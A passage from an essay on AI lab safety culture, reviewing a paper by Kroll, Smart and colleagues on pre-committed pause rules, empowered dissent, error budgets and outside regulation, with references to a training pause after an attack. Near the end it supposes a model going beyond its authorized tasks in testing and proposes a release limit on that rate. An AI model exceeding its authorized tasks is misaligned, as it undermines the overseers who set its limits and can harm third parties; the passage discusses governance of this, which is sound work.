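Robinson wants developers to borrow from industries with a longer experience of danger. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, agree, but they warn against treating culture as something managers can deploy. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they write that engineers often think of culture as an operating system to install. In their view, it grows out of an organization's history and its distribution of power, and it determines which safety actions people regard as legitimate.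 A junior pilot in a good culture may overrule a captain, but her decision will stand only if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a crash.

They support this with lessons from past disasters that they think AI companies have not learned, about constant rushing, incentives that reward growth, and managers who do not want bad news. One example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly. The bank changed the model's assumptions and collapsed about two and a half years later. Another is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which launched despite engineers' warnings about the cold.

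Their most useful argument for the exercise above is that letting people raise concerns achieves little unless the organization has agreed in advance to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that staff do not have to win the argument again each time. This helps separate the two readings of a pause. If OpenAI had written down before July which events would stop training, it was keeping its word when it paused in August. If managers decided on the pause after the attack, it was a reaction, however sensible. By the same test, Anthropic's rewritten policy is a step down, because it replaced a decision made in advance with one that depends on what competitors are doing.

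They are sceptical about official critics for a similar reason. In experiments, people assigned to play devil's advocate have limited effect when the others know the dissent is not genuine. A critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions may only make a company look well scrutinized. If OpenAI hired ten nuclear safety engineers, as Robinson might like, but gave them no power over releases, they would probably write good reports and the launches would go ahead anyway.

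The paper has weaknesses as evidence. Nearly all its cases are disasters, although many companies that rush and reward growth never have one. It does not test whether its recommended practices would reduce harm from AI, and it rejects talk of AI as an existential risk. Balesni, who had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent, would disagree about the risk, but the advice about dissent does not depend on who is right.

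Its claim that culture cannot be installed is somewhat stronger than its own best example allows. That example is site reliability engineering, a method large internet companies use to keep their services running. A team sets an error budget, the amount of failure it will tolerate. A service that promises to work 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and once it has used up those minutes, new features wait. Managers can override this, but the process is deliberately difficult and they have to explain their decision afterwards. The rule was introduced on purpose, and according to Kroll and colleagues, part of the job of the staff who run it is to build a safety culture around it. So managers can install a rule, and habits may grow around it, provided that leaders accept the delay the first time it stops a launch.

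An AI developer could do the same by setting a limit in advance on how often a model may go beyond its authorized tasks in testing, and delaying release if the model exceeds it. It is doubtful that the rule would hold, because an internet company loses money itself when its service fails, whereas the damage from the July attack fell first on Hugging Face. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation. Robinson, from inside OpenAI, came to much the same view about incentives. A protected channel for reporting hazards, like those in aviation and medicine, would be one such outside rule. It would also have helped in October, because the three researchers and OpenAI could then have argued about whether the channel covered a particular message to METR.
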